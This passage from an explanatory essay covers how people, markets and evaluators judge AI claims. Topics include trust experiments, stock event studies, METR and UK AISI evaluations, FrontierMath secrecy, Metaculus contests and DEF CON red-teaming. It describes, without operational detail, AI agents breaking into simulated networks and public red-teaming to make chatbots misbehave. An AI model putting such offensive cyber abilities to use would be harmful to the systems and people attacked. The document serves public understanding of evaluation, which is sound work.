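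Even with experience, some people kept assuming that an AI that was good at one task would be good at another. In a second experiment, 117 people chose 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI was much better than the person on one set of problems (66% against 23%) and worse on the other (66% against 78%), so the best policy was to use it only for the first set. When the AI had a name and seemed to type out its answers, 34% of participants ended up using it for both sets, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". The groups had fewer than 60 people each, so the figures are rough, but they support Jonathan Hurst's complaint that viewers expect a dancing humanoid to do whatever a human dancer could.

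Other experiments had similar results. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work in which people could predict fairly well how a person's performance on one task would carry over to another, but did badly at predicting this for a language model.

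### When a machine fails in public

If people overrate AI after an impressive success, they might also underrate it after a silly failure. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people avoided a forecasting program after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

Dreyfuss and Raux found something similar with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parents advice. They showed 905 current or expectant parents some of its wrong answers. Other parents had rated all the answers as equally useless, but some were more understandable mistakes. If asked which car seat to buy, for example, a person would be more likely to misunderstand and explain where to install it than to list baby foods. Of the parents who saw the understandable errors, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with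 39% of those who saw the strange ones. Only about 15 parents in the first group (3.3%) and six in the second (1.3%) later used Dewey. Most of Dewey's answers were good, so the parents who gave up on it because of a strange error probably underrated it.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, and earned 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Someone indifferent to risk should bid 50 cents multiplied by the chance they think the tool has of succeeding. The average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five, which correspond to chances of 54%, 48% and 42%.

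The success rate that people saw fell by 40 percentage points between the best and worst groups, but the confidence implied by their bids fell by only 12. They had some reason to be cautious, since ten diagrams are a small sample and they had to write their own instructions for the tool. Even so, their reaction to failure looks too weak rather than too strong. Errors on easy diagrams lowered the bids by only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

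These results do not show whether failures damage AI's reputation as much as successes improve it. In the maths experiment, the difficulty of the problem mattered about twice as much after a success as after a failure. But Dreyfuss and Raux point out that the problem people were predicting was also hard, so a success on another hard problem may have seemed more relevant. A fair test would use a success and a failure that were equally surprising, and ask about tasks of every difficulty.

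### News of progress

Most people read about AI's achievements instead of watching them. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) gave 1,491 Americans three short excerpts to read, either about advances in AI or about other science. Readers trusted the AI advances less than the other science, by 0.75 standard deviations in linguistics, 0.23 in medicine and 1.22 in dating.

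Those are large differences, but the excerpts covered different topics. In the dating category, one group read about romance with chatbots and the other about the brain chemistry of love, and many people would be warier of the first even if they had no general opinion of AI. Everyone also read some kind of news, so the experiment has no baseline for telling whether news of an AI advance raises or lowers trust in AI.

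Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how the predicted timing of job losses from AI affects people's beliefs. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises their experiment with 2,440 American adults, some of whom read that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while others read no forecast. All three forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment, but the nearer dates generally caused no more concern than 2060 did. The forecasts did not affect support for policies such as a universal basic income. Menon called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn" in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. Zhang had found much the same in three earlier experiments, which the Berkman Klein Center (2019) describes.

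The participants in these studies read experts' predictions. Seeing a machine do the work might affect their beliefs more, and this would be easy to test. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch Cognition's film of Devin, the film with Carl Brown's corrections, or nothing. They could then ask all three groups how soon they expect programs to replace programmers, and ask again a month later.

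Researchers have sometimes surveyed audiences at real events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, taken before and after they heard about the danger that AI might pose to humanity's survival. It notes that comparatively little work has examined how audiences revise such beliefs. A survey like this measures change in the same people, but people who choose to attend a talk are not typical, and some may give the answer they think the speaker would like.

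### Polls and persistence

Polls taken before and after a famous event cannot establish how the event affected beliefs. With 1,000 people in each poll, sampling error alone can easily produce a difference of four percentage points. A larger change could still have come from other things that happened between the polls, such as new products, layoffs and people's own use of chatbots at work.

In spring 2024, 75% of the people asked about AI in Nikolova and Angrisani's nationally representative US panel rated their awareness of new developments at one or two out of five. Many Americans had probably never heard of events that seemed enormous to people in the industry.

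Public attention also fades fast. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) tracked posts on the social network about R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. The posts surged, then died away by 1 March. But beliefs can outlast the discussion. The Seoul students who had watched or read about AlphaGo's match still rated the program above Lee Sedol a month later.

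### Reporters and company sources

*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that a large share of coverage repeated technology companies' agendas, for example by passing on announcements of new products. Product stories were even more dominant in the specialist technology press. Part of the reason is that reporters who are short of time rely on press releases. The study cites an earlier count in which five specialist websites each published an average of 50 articles a day. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites another study in which news coverage favoured experts from industry over academics.

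Some coverage is negative even though it relies on companies. According to *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), North American articles about AI contain an unusual number of warnings. Much of the difference from other regions disappears after controlling for tone, because North American news is more negative in general. A negative article about an AI-run shop may therefore reflect the news outlet's usual tone as well as how the shop is doing.

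Researchers can fairly easily classify articles by topic, tone and choice of expert. Counting how often articles mention the limits of a test would take much more work, because researchers would have to compare each article with the test's documentation. To count corrections, they would have to return to the same articles weeks later. The coverage of Eugene Goostman suggests that corrections are worth counting, since the BBC and Phys.org both left parts of the original announcement uncorrected.

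### An event study of Nvidia

An *event study* compares a share's return around a certain date with the return it would probably have had anyway. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is the share's average return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from the preceding months.

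The best-known example in AI is the fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's share price on Monday 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives the day's returns as −17.0% for Nvidia and −1.5% for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If α is zero and β is 2, meaning that Nvidia usually moves twice as much as the market, its expected return was 2 × −1.5%, or −3%, and its abnormal return was −14%. Nvidia lost a reported $600 billion in market value (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*). By this calculation, the general fall in the market explains about $100 billion of that loss, and almost $500 billion remains unexplained.

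The S&P 500's 1.5% fall probably overstates the wider market's reaction. Nvidia made up 6 or 7% of the index, and its own fall accounts for about one percentage point of the drop, so the rest of the market hardly moved.

A drop this large in one day is far too big to be ordinary variation, but its size doesn't show what caused it. R1's published scores roughly matched those of OpenAI's o1 in maths and science, but they had already been public for a week, and investors seem to have cared more about cost. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training the underlying model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, while outside estimates for GPT-4 were around $79 million. It also charged $2.19 for the same amount of output that cost $60 from OpenAI's o1-preview. If good AI needed so little computing, Nvidia might sell far fewer chips.

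The pattern of gains and losses supports this explanation. *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025) reports that other chipmakers also fell, as did utilities, which had been expecting to sell electricity to data centres. Meta, which buys chips instead of selling them, rose 1.9%. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) finds that American companies with the most exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those with the least, as one would expect if investors thought AI had become cheaper to use.

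DeepSeek reported most of its cost figures itself, and analysts later questioned them. The fear that cheaper AI would reduce demand for chips also turned out to be wrong, at least for the next year. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later, because lower prices led people to use much more AI.

Taboga compares R1 with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. K3 was also close to the best models of its time, but it was not especially cheap.

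| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no price | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no price | −35.1% |

*Changes in closing prices, from Taboga.*

The index moved similarly after the two releases, but individual share prices moved differently. This suggests that investors drew different conclusions from each release, and that in July they worried mainly about Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that sold similar models. However, investors were already revaluing chipmakers that week, and fighting between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Taboga therefore treats these figures as descriptions of what happened, not as estimates of what the models caused.

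### Bard's wrong answer

In an advertisement, Google's new chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023. Fortune reported the loss under the headline *A robot’s $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023).

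The error was one of several pieces of bad news for Alphabet. In the Reuters story *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Coulter and Bensinger also mention a Google event that "failed to dazzle" and investors' worry that the company was losing ground to Microsoft. Microsoft had just announced that it would put ChatGPT into its search engine and office software, and its shares rose 3%, according to The Conversation. Alphabet's shares had gained 15% since the start of the year, so some investors may have been looking for a reason to sell.

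An event study with daily prices gives a single abnormal return for the error and the event together, so it can't separate their effects. Minute-by-minute prices might help if traders learned about the error and watched the event at different times. Traders could learn little about Bard's ability from the error, since ChatGPT made similar mistakes, but it may have persuaded them that Google was rushing. The error probably contributed to the fall in Google's market value, but the evidence doesn't justify attributing the whole $100 billion to it.

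### Averages over many releases

Researchers can reduce the effect of coincidental news by averaging over many dates, because unrelated events should push prices up about as often as down. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) did this for 29 releases by leading developers. Over the three days around a release, the shares of companies most exposed to AI outperformed those of the least exposed by an average of 1.09%. Around 36 releases by other developers, the gap was 0.29%. About 0.4 points of the 1.09% gap came on the day before the release, so some traders had probably anticipated the news.

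Investors evidently distinguish important models from minor ones. But the leading developers also hold the biggest launches, with the most demo videos and benchmark scores, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a model's ability from the effect of its publicity.

Publicity and share prices do not always move together. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studied announcements about AI agents in early 2026. Around the 24 February announcement, trading roughly doubled both in companies that sell technology services and in a comparison group. But prices fell most sharply among companies whose revenue the agents most directly threatened. The paper calls this result exploratory, but it suggests that a surge of attention does not necessarily mean a change in belief.

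Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined American government bonds, whose prices don't depend on any AI company's profits, around 30 AI release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the annual returns that buyers will earn, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower about six weeks later.

With a window of 15 trading days on each side of the release, chance would produce a result this strong between 4% and 8% of the time, depending on the test. With 30 days on each side, the figures are 13% and 15%. This is decent evidence of an immediate effect but weak evidence that it lasts.

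It is also hard to tell what the bond buyers believed. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save, and yields should rise. Andrews and Farboodi consider several explanations for the fall in yields, including lower expectations for ordinary people's spending and a flow of AI profits to wealthy people who save most of their income. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, thetwocents and two finance researchers suggest another explanation, that AI makes government debt safer. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Some of those estimates are statistically weak, but they are a reason not to treat every release as the same kind of news.

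### Prices without a market

Private funding rounds are much harder to interpret. Nvidia's share price updates every second, but a start-up may get a new valuation only once or twice a year, and investors often agree on it weeks before the public hears about it. Arena's valuation, for example, rose from $1.7 billion to $3.1 billion in the nine months to October 2026, while its revenue more than tripled. An event study cannot isolate the effect of one product launch or one critical paper over a period that long.

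The investors most eager to buy also set the price, because sceptics have no shares to sell. New investors often get protections that earlier shareholders lack, such as the right to be repaid first, so multiplying the price they pay per share by the total number of shares can overstate the company's value. They have usually also seen the company's private accounts and product trials, so a high valuation after a popular film may reflect something the public never saw.

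Futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic now trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and have daily prices. Around the release of Kimi K3, the OpenAI futures fell by 5.0% and the Anthropic futures by 1.8%. Taboga warns that these contracts may carry little information, partly because they can be thinly traded.

### Do forecasters change their minds?

On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, one question is when a single AI system will pass a demanding Turing test, control a robot capably and do well on several tests of knowledge. Andrews and Farboodi compared the median forecast 15 days before and 15 days after each of the 30 releases in their study. The median date moved earlier in 17 cases and later in 13.

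Good forecasters already expect new models to be better than old ones, so they should move the date earlier only when a model is better than they expected, and later when a good model is slightly disappointing. A fairly even split is therefore what one would hope to see from people who don't overreact to launches. It doesn't show that forecasters take little notice of them, even though a tossed coin would come up heads at least 17 times in 30 about 29% of the time.

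Bond yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought the forecast date forward, so the forecasters and the bond market may have been responding to some of the same information. Even the other 13 releases seem to have made forecasters slightly more optimistic about AI progress, on average, on different questions, such as whether human-level AI will arrive before 2040. But each window also included a month of other news, and the forecasts can't be used to tell whether people had watched the launch film, read the benchmark scores or tried the model themselves.

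## How independent evaluators work, and what they share with the shows

Third-party evaluators can provide firmer evidence than a launch film. Three of the best known are METR, a Californian non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete; Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress; and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government. They mostly work without an audience. But they often depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and their findings appear in the developers' own reports, as Vending-Bench scores do.

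### Tasks and repeated runs

METR mostly chooses software tasks that a program can grade, and has skilled people do them to find out how long they take. It uses the results to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of job that the model completes half the time. If a job takes a person t minutes and the model's horizon is h minutes, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

METR estimates b from the results, and a larger b means the success rate falls faster as jobs get longer. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the model will complete 80% of 15-minute jobs and 20% of four-hour jobs.

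UK AISI's *cyber ranges* are simulated computer networks that an AI agent has to break into by itself, in many steps. The strongest model it had tested by spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed one of them in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Reported success rates depend heavily on how testers count repeated attempts. UK AISI reports the average success of single attempts. On one of its own sets of hacking challenges, OpenAI has counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. Under this rule, a model that succeeds 30% of the time would nearly always pass, just as a robot with that success rate nearly always gets at least one good take in ten. OpenAI's method is reasonable for hacking, because a real attacker can also keep trying, but comparing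 the two figures directly would be badly misleading.

Evaluators also revise their estimates in public. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. In February it shortened that to 4.7 months, and two new models then exceeded the faster trend. UK AISI could not yet tell whether the trend had changed or the new results were a one-time jump.

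### Access and payment

An evaluator usually tests a model by sending questions to the developer's computers, which lets the developer read and keep the questions. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model itself, but developers almost never hand over a leading model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a way around this problem. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini, without seeing the model's weights, on questions that Google could not see. The method relied on special hardware that can prove which software it is running. Some trust was still needed, because Google controlled part of the chain.

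The problem of who pays evaluators is harder to solve with hardware. METR does not take money from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits from them. British taxpayers fund UK AISI. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million around the time of its launch, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that charitable money is too unpredictable and too scarce, and proposes that the big developers pay into a common fund. That would weaken the link between a company's payment and its own evaluation result. The fund would still depend on the industry, so it would need rules to stop companies from cutting its budget after a bad year.

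### The minimum conditions for independence

On 4 December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published a standard called AEF-1. Its eight founding members include METR, AVERI and the research organisation RAND. The standard sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent:

- The evaluator can put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings.
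- It has enough computing power to explore and repeat tests.
- It has enough time to do the work thoroughly.
- It decides what to test, how to test it and how to present the results.
- It is open about its methods.

AEF-1 also covers payment that depends on the outcome, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. The European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions, but the details are not settled in law. In June 2026 the European Commission was still asking experts, in its *Call for participants* (2026), how independent and qualified outside evaluators of the riskiest models should be.

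These conditions apply to one evaluation at a time. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue that an independent evaluator must also be able to repeat its tests and continue testing for years. Their main example is a 2025 exercise in which several countries' AI institutes tested agents together. Britain and Singapore led the exercise and its main tests. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test material into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any models. It was properly credited as a co-author, but that doesn't show it could have checked the result by itself.

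The same question applies to richer evaluators. METR can write whatever it likes about an unreleased model, but it can't repeat the test if the developer withdraws access. An evaluator that wants future access also has a reason to be polite to the developer, even if nobody asks it to be.

### Who sees which signals

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, set out what each group has to go on when it judges a model.

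| Group | What it goes by |
|---|---|
| Developers | Private tests, user data and sales, as well as everything public |
| Evaluators | Results of the tests they design and run |
| Customers | Published rankings, news and their own experience |
| Regulators | Public rankings, technical reports, audits and reported incidents |
| Funders | Scores, sales, press coverage and past incidents |
| Media | Scores, market changes, incidents and government action |

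*The six groups in the model by Dave and colleagues.*

Only the developers see their private tests, and customers are the only outsiders who learn about a model by using it for their own work. Funders and reporters rely heavily on scores. They also pay attention to each other, because news coverage affects funding and reporters write about funding. A launch event reaches both groups on the same day, often before any outsider has been able to test the model.

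Dave and colleagues also turned this picture into a computer simulation, in which AI models play the developers, regulators and funders. A simulated developer's published score never falls, because the software reports the best result so far, roughly as companies do. Funders give more money to high scorers, who spend it on whatever the tests reward, so a test can change the models as well as measure them. The simulation depends on weights that the researchers chose, and they use it to suggest hypotheses rather than to predict what real companies will do.

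### A cup and a comparison at Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a controlled comparison and a public contest, the Metaculus Cup, which people and AI systems can enter. Metaculus (2026) describes the autumn edition as a weekly batch of topical questions with $5,000 in prizes and a guest forecaster to beat. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup, and AFP reported that no AI had won before.

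The comparison puts ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots on the same questions. Each group's forecasts are combined into a team forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher, which is a statistical tie.

On a yes-or-no question, the gap in points between the two teams is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave the actual outcome. If the bots gave it 70%, a professional lead of 0.26 points means the professionals gave it 70.2%. In spring 2025 the professionals led by 20 points, which corresponds to the professionals giving 70% and the bots about 57%.

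Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 93.5% of the time. This implies a standard error of roughly 3.2 points, so the true gap could be anything from about 6 points in the bots' favour to 6.5 in the professionals'. That range rules out a lead like the one in 2025, but either side could still be somewhat better.

The Cup result is compatible with this. A Cup has only about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that luck plays a large part in every such contest. In the spring Cup, people took first and second place and an AI took third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places shortly before the summer Cup ended. If those ten entrants were equally good and luck decided their order, AI systems would take the top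 two places 22% of the time (5/10 × 4/9).

The opponents were also different. Anyone can enter the Cup, and many people answer only a few questions, while a bot answers them all, which improves its rank. Figures in *AI forecasting in 2026* put one of Metaculus's own bots 33rd in the spring Cup among 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. In the summer comparison, every bot faced ten selected professionals, four of whom each beat every bot.

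Both results fit the view that the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people. An AI winning the forecasting cup makes a better headline, but the comparison is much stronger evidence because it has a margin of error and Metaculus has run it in much the same way since 2024.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, reasonably objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared new models with an old set of human forecasts. But the company also says Metaculus's professionals won every comparison "by a large margin", and by Wilson's figures the spring 2026 margin was only 1.25 points.

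### Checking the claims about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting software weaknesses. It considered the model too dangerous for general release and let selected organisations use it to secure their software, with up to $100 million in free use. Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. A warning that a product is dangerously good also advertises it, and most outsiders couldn't try the model.

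Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examined the two abilities separately. For exploiting weaknesses, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of it, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equal because they relied on tests of an earlier version of Mythos, or on benchmarks where both models were already close to the maximum score.

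The evidence on finding weaknesses was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious weaknesses recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level, but the organisations had also begun spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same weaknesses for the same money. When the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, tried Mythos, it found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched curl's code, so there may have been little left to find.

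Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploitation was real but the gain in discovery was uncertain. It thought Mythos's advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which faults were serious. Even this advantage varied between users. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks had a false alarm rate of about 30% with Mythos and two other models, though the rate fell once the company gave the models more information about its systems.

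The review is limited because Epoch AI ran hardly any of these tests itself, and several of the scores came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI also had to estimate how many problems in some benchmarks were solvable. To settle the question about discovery, someone would have to give Mythos and an older model the same code and the same budget. Still, the review let readers accept half of Anthropic's claim and suspend judgement on the other half, which they couldn't do from the announcement alone.

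### Evaluators in OpenAI's broadcast

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI ended a series of daily product broadcasts by showing o3, a model it had not yet released. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, joined the broadcast to announce o3's score on the foundation's benchmark, ARC-AGI. Each problem shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. These puzzles are easy for most people but had been very hard for AI.

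The foundation had tested o3 on 100 puzzles that it kept off the internet. The model solved 75.7% within the foundation's cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. The foundation's threshold for human performance was 85%. With 100 puzzles, the margin of error on the higher score is about 6.5 points either way, so o3's true success rate could have been above or below the threshold.

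This was a proper test by an outsider, and the foundation published the scores and its reasons for caution the same day. It noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, and that the model still failed some puzzles people find easy. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, wrote that he did not think o3 was artificial general intelligence. Viewers of the broadcast mostly saw the score. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, the foundation tested it again and it scored at most 53%. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was not the one from December.

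In the same broadcast, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI first disclosed that day, in a note added to its paper, that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Its contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI admitted in January that it should have been more open, and began holding back the solutions to 50 problems so that it could check OpenAI's results.

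After o3's release, Epoch AI tested it independently and got about 10%. OpenAI had used a different version of the model, probably more computing power, and an earlier set of problems, so the gap does not prove that it cheated. But anyone who bought access to o3 because of the December figures got a model that scored much lower on both benchmarks. Programmers who downloaded Llama 4 had likewise found that it did much worse than its Arena score suggested.

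A benchmark funded by a developer can still be useful. FrontierMath's problems were original and difficult, and without OpenAI's money there might have been far fewer of them. The harm came from the secrecy, because readers who knew about the funding and the access could have asked for an independent test before believing the score.

### Charts with few long tasks

METR's chart of time horizons is probably the most widely shared picture of AI progress. When METR published it in March 2025, the length of software jobs that AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months for six years. The chart is based on 170 tasks, but most of them are short, and only 14 took people more than eight hours.

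That was enough while models failed at anything longer than an hour. In November 2025 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A model that completes seven of 14 long tasks could have a true success rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%, and one or two badly designed tasks can shift the estimate a lot.

METR publishes these intervals and warns about them, but people who share the chart often quote only the central figure. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set to 228 tasks, 31 of which took more than eight hours. More long tasks would help, but they are expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one. The long-run trend is much more reliable than any single point because it draws on many models over several years.

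A review led by the Oxford Internet Institute examined 445 academic benchmarks in 2025 and found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. About half set out to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining it clearly. A test that experts run without an audience can therefore have too few trials and an unclear definition of what the score measures, just as a televised match can.

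### Private questions and public scrutiny

If an evaluator publishes its questions, developers may train on them, even by accident. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten old programming problems from a contest website and none of ten recent ones. If the evaluator keeps the questions secret, outsiders can't check whether they are fair or happen to suit a paying client.

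Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's questions private but publishing what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, works roughly like this. Candidates can't see the questions beforehand, but anyone can read studies of how well the scores predict university grades. The questions also have to be kept from anyone who stands to gain from a high score. FrontierMath's problems were hidden from the public, but the company with the most to gain could see them.

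Hidden questions may not always make a test more accurate. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, replacing public tests with hidden ones narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on ten of 13 benchmarks but widened it on three. One of the three, a test of clinical reasoning, was meant to depend mainly on medical knowledge, but its hidden version gave more credit for general reasoning. The simulated developers were already strong at this, so their scores rose although users were no better served. It is unknown whether real benchmarks behave this way, but the example is a good reason to publish a test's design, since an outside doctor could then object that the test rewards the wrong ability.

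Secrecy is easier to justify when publishing the answers could cause harm. UK AISI notes that openness about methods can conflict with preventing others from reproducing a worrying ability, and that evaluators have not settled how much to share. A full record of a successful cyberattack would let outsiders check the result but would also help attackers.

### What members of the public can add

In August 2023, more than 2,000 people at DEF CON, a large computer security conference in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots from eight developers misbehave. Security specialists call this *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system to find its faults before somebody else does. The White House had announced the event, and the developers took part voluntarily. Other organisers have since held smaller events, including one in Tulsa, Oklahoma, in February 2024 that focused on uses of AI in Black communities.

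Researchers who observed the DEF CON event and interviewed 28 people involved in red-teaming call such temporary groups "experimental publics". They distinguish two reasons for inviting the public. The first is that a company may want ordinary people to find faults it can then fix. The second is that people may have a right to help decide what counts as a fault, because a chatbot's answers about an election or a neighbourhood affect them and its makers may know little about either. On the second view, public discussion of the failures is part of the oversight, even if it produces no score.

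Engineers may underestimate the second reason. Half of the benchmarks in the Oxford review lacked a proper definition of what they were measuring, and more computing power cannot settle what "harmless" should mean to the people a system might harm. Specialists can miss problems with these definitions that a mixed group of visitors would quickly notice.

Such events are much worse at measuring how often a model fails. People at a hacking conference are not typical users, and they try some topics far more than others. One persistent visitor may produce dozens of failures that are all versions of the same trick. If one chatbot fails twice as often as another, it may simply have attracted better attackers. Developers also choose whether to take part and what to fix afterwards, so a company can gain a reputation for openness without giving the public any real power over its product.

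Public shows and independent evaluations work well together if the organisers run them as separate steps. Visitors can suggest failures to test and argue about which ones matter. An evaluator can then turn each failure into a task and run it hundreds of times on every model. This second step has no audience, but it still needs funding.
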